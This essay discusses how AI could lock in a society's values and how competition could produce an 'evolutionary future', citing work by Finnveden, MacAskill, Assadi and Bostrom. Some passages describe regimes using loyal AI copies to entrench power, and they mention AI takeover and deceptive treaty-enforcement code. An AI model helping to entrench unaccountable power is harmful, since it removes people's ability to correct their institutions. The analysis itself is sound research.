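No ruler has managed to make a society's values permanent. Rulers die and their successors disagree with them. Soldiers change sides, and judges read new meanings into old constitutions. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove most of these sources of change.

Comparing copies of a file to correct errors, as Shulman had already suggested, can work extremely well. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, the chance that most of them are corrupted is about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. Keeping the copies far apart protects them from a single fire or war, and checking them every day instead of every year makes errors even rarer.

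Even a perfectly preserved constitution can be ambiguous, but a regime could also preserve an AI that understood what its founders meant, and ask a fresh copy to decide each new case. It could use similar copies as officials and soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a regime that saves a perfectly loyal AI and keeps replacing its workforce with new copies, so that no worker has time to develop doubts.

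Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. This assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent agents could interrupt it.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from storing values to acting on them. In today's AI systems, goals and knowledge are hard to separate because they come from the same training, so an AI that learns something important may also change its goals. If the goals were in a separate file, the AI's owners could protect that file while the AI kept learning. Without one, they could keep resetting the AI, but it would lose what it had learned.

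A very cautious regime might forbid any reasoning that could change its values, including most philosophy. But new technologies often raise philosophical questions, such as whether a digital mind can suffer or who counts as a citizen. A regime that refused to consider these questions might have to give up some technologies. It could do this safely only if it ruled the world, because rivals could use those technologies to overtake it.

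*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is possible. Karnofsky had earlier called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history, and his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*). In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates how much could soon become fixed. He expects the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

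In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists things that could make values permanent, including AI-enforced institutions, concentrated power, the settlement of space and people who never die. Several of these could preserve good values as well as bad ones. MacAskill says he is not confident that they will happen.

### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

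Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it. A market that a society deliberately sets up to get cheaper bread doesn't count either.

Assadi considers three conditions that might prevent such a future. One is a world government, which could ban a harmful practice everywhere, so nobody would gain an advantage by adopting it.

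No state has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have tended to become larger. Countries might gradually hand over power to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump today could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. But that might not be enough for conquest, since a much poorer country with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is a small fraction of the time that Earth will support life.

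The second condition is strong coordination without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries have sometimes coordinated in a similar way, as when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

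Agreements between countries are often harder because neither side can trust the other's promises. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100. Both expect the first to have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they expect fighting to destroy 20 of that value. War is then worth 48 to the first country and 32 to the second, so both would do better to divide the territory 60–40. But the first country may use its 60 to build a bigger army and come back for the rest, so the second may prefer to fight now.

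Agreements might become easier if people came to want similar things, or if they became so rich that they had little to gain from fighting. Assadi cautions that the effect of wealth depends on people valuing an extra pound less when they already have plenty. Future decision-makers, including digital ones, may not share this feature of human psychology.

Assadi's third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group live as it liked without being conquered. Before long-distance sailing, farmers could not reach hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, so the islanders could keep their way of life even though farming could support much larger populations.

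The strategy of competing now and enjoying the results later also depends on eventually reaching a place that nobody can attack.

### The chance that all three are missing

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

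The numbers below are only an illustration, not Assadi's estimates.

| Condition | Chance that it is absent, given that those above are absent | Chance that all conditions so far are absent |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Strong coordination | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Strong defensive advantage | 0.6 | 0.34 |

If these numbers are right, an evolutionary future is at least 34% likely. The probability could be higher, because a world government might fail to control competition or might collapse. The 34% bound assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI for long enough. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the bound falls to 30%.

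To get the bound below 1%, someone would have to be 99% sure of one condition, or about 79% sure of each in turn. Assadi's main point is that people who dismiss the possibility must be very confident about how the distant future will be organised.

The chances in the table have to be conditional because the conditions affect one another. If countries fail to form a world government because they distrust each other, they will probably struggle to coordinate in other ways too. But if they fail because nobody can conquer anyone else, a strong defensive advantage becomes more likely.

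The formula also relies on the premise that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi finds it difficult to see what could, but there are at least three possibilities:

- Several weak protections might work together. A moderate defensive advantage and a few reliable treaties could be enough, even if neither would be enough alone.
- Selection might be too slow to matter. States rarely disappear today, so a harsh state's advantage could take thousands of years to change the world.
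- Competition might lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway, for instance because kindness continues to help groups succeed.

Slow selection only delays an evolutionary future, so it is a poor answer to a worry about permanence. The other two are more serious. If there is a 25% chance that one of them would prevent an evolutionary future when all three of Assadi's conditions are missing, the 34% bound falls to 25%. The argument still holds after this correction, but the exact bound depends on a premise that nobody can test.

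### Does space favour defence?

Almost everything people could ever own is outside the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that spacecraft could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Whether a group with good values could keep its share may depend on how easy it is to defend a star system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the defender would probably have the advantage in a war between star systems. An attacker would have to cross an enormous distance, and there would be little trade between stars to fight over. A defender could also surround its system with dust. If an attacking ship hit a milligram of dust at 99% of the speed of light, the collision would release about as much energy as 130 tonnes of TNT. The attacker could slow down first, but it would have to carry the means to brake and would give the defender more time to prepare.

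The expansion of the universe would eventually provide an even better defence. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. But ruthless groups could take over long before then.

Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space favours defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of this, and they don't estimate how much dust a defender would need. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%. On that estimate, leaving the "locusts" unrestrained might lose only about 20% of the future's expected value.

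The same commenter raised a danger that dust could not stop. Some physicists think empty space might be able to collapse into a more stable state, destroying everything as it spread at close to the speed of light. Nobody knows whether this *vacuum decay* can be triggered. If it can, one small group could threaten everyone else, however well they defended their borders.

Even a strong defensive advantage would protect whoever arrives first, whether or not their values are good. If two fleets have the same top speed and one leaves ten years earlier, it can reach every star system first. A group that spends those ten years thinking about what to do with the stars may find them all taken, with no way to capture them. Strong defences could therefore end competition over territory once it is claimed, but intensify the race to claim it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on rules for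 sharing space long before anyone can launch such a fleet.

### The danger of the remedy

Bostrom argued that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A single country could ease competition between its workers by taxing overwork and subsidising leisure. But it would then grow more slowly than countries without such policies, so competition between countries would still favour overwork. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could adopt these policies without falling behind.

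A singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a powerful AI, a stable alliance or even a moral code enforced worldwide. It would not have to control everything. Bostrom preferred taxes and subsidies to a complete ban on efficient but joyless ways of working, because society could then still use those methods where they were most productive. To keep control across space, a singleton could send out only colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass that wish on.

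Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that his claim is closer to Assadi's than it seems. A permanent alliance of countries, for example, would count as both strong coordination in Assadi's sense and a singleton in Bostrom's. A strong defensive advantage is the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim, because it would let a country that controls no others keep policies that make it less competitive.

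The main danger of a singleton is that a bad government without rivals can survive however badly it performs. The same lack of rivals makes a singleton useful, because it lets a good government protect values even when doing so lowers its performance. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its people would have nowhere to flee and no freer country to compare it with. Its leaders could also follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier than working out which changes are safe.

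Bostrom himself warned that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive regime. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would add to that risk. Even a democratic world government could do lasting harm if the majority banned something valuable. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider some of the best things money can buy.

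Robin Hanson suspects that a world government would decay, as companies, legal systems and software tend to, because no competitor would force it to improve. If he is right, a world government might not last for ever, whether it is tyrannical or good.

How much centralised control is worth risking depends on how bad uncontrolled competition would be. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a good singleton would lead to one worth 90, and a tyranny to one worth 5. If competition would lead to one worth 40, creating a singleton is a better bet if it has more than a 41% chance of being good. If competition would lead to one worth 70, the chance must be more than 76%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who expects competition to keep producing prosperity should be much more reluctant to centralise power.

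There is also a good case for waiting to form a singleton, because a competitive world can form one later, while people living under a bad one may never get rid of it. But waiting is risky if competition changes people's values in the meantime, because whoever eventually sets up the singleton may no longer care about what has been lost.

Anyone who wants more control also has to show that it would work. Assadi measures tractability by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce the probability of value erosion, and he expects the reduction to be small compared with what such effort could achieve for other risks. If competition determines history more than leaders' decisions do, a leader's decision to stop value erosion may not achieve much.

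### Limiting competition without a world ruler

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to restrain locust-like agents, despite the dangers. An audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, and Carlsmith largely agreed. The hard part is getting countries that don't trust one another to agree on specific limits.

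AI might help countries bargain. Suppose two countries are negotiating a limit on military drones. The first would accept any limit from 200 to 500, and the second any limit from 400 to 900. Neither wants to reveal its full range, because the other country would then push for whichever end of that range suited it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each country could tell its range to an AI delegate. The two delegates could find that any limit from 400 to 500 would suit both countries, announce a limit of 450 and forget everything else.

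The countries would still need a reason to keep the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining environmental treaties should first deposit a large sum of money, to be lost if they break the rules. A country that could gain 10 by secretly building more drones would have no reason to do so if it was certain to lose a deposit of 15. If it had only a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to be more than 20.

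Another possibility is a *treaty bot*, a machine that rival countries would build together to enforce their agreement. But each country would worry that its rivals had hidden something in the code. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed why. Entrants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked reliable but would accept fake warheads. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real weapon. A country using it could have got credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real warheads.

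Treaty bots could also create the permanence they were meant to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a bot might keep enforcing an agreement after both countries had come to regret it. An expiry date would avoid this, but a country planning to break the agreement could then wait for it to expire. A sensible compromise might be to let the countries change the agreement together but not let either withdraw on its own.

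Better lie detection has similar risks. It could help leaders convince each other that they mean what they say, but a dictator could also use it to find critics.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to stop any one group from becoming too powerful to bargain with. They suggest spreading data centres and the supply chain for advanced chips across several democratic countries, and giving many people and organisations access to the best AI. This reduces the risk of tyranny but leaves more competitors, so it works best alongside rules that bind them all. Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote coordination between countries than a world government.

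### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Assadi argues that an evolutionary future could meet this definition without being miserable, because falling dramatically short of the best possible future would be enough.

This makes the definition easier to meet than it may seem. The best possible future could be many times better than a merely good one, and competition selects for success, not goodness. Success and goodness may be related, since the modern world contains many good things and is partly a product of competition. But unless they match almost perfectly, the future could fall enormously short of the best possible one.

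Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, so humanity is unlikely to reach one by accident. Humanity might still reach one deliberately. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In an evolutionary future, nobody could aim at a good result in this way.

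Whether the shortfall counts as a catastrophe depends on what someone values. Suppose competition leads to a stable world of 10 billion happy people, when a better-organised one could have supported 10 trillion equally happy ones across many star systems. Someone who adds up everyone's happiness would say that 99.9% of the possible value had been lost, while someone who thinks extra people don't make the world better might see little wrong with it. But both would probably call it a catastrophe if competition eliminated consciousness, as in Bostrom's story of the mindless outsourcers.

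Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be permanent. A thousand years of overwork followed by a recovery would be terrible for those who lived through it, but would not qualify. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a broader term. They call a development a *grand challenge* if the way people handle it significantly changes the expected value of the future. A global tyranny that people had a tiny chance of overthrowing would count, even though that chance means humanity has not strictly lost its potential.

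The 34% in the earlier example is therefore not the probability of an existential catastrophe. If that figure is right and half of all evolutionary futures would be bad enough to count as one, the risk is 17% or more. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be, and concludes only that value erosion may plausibly be an existential risk.
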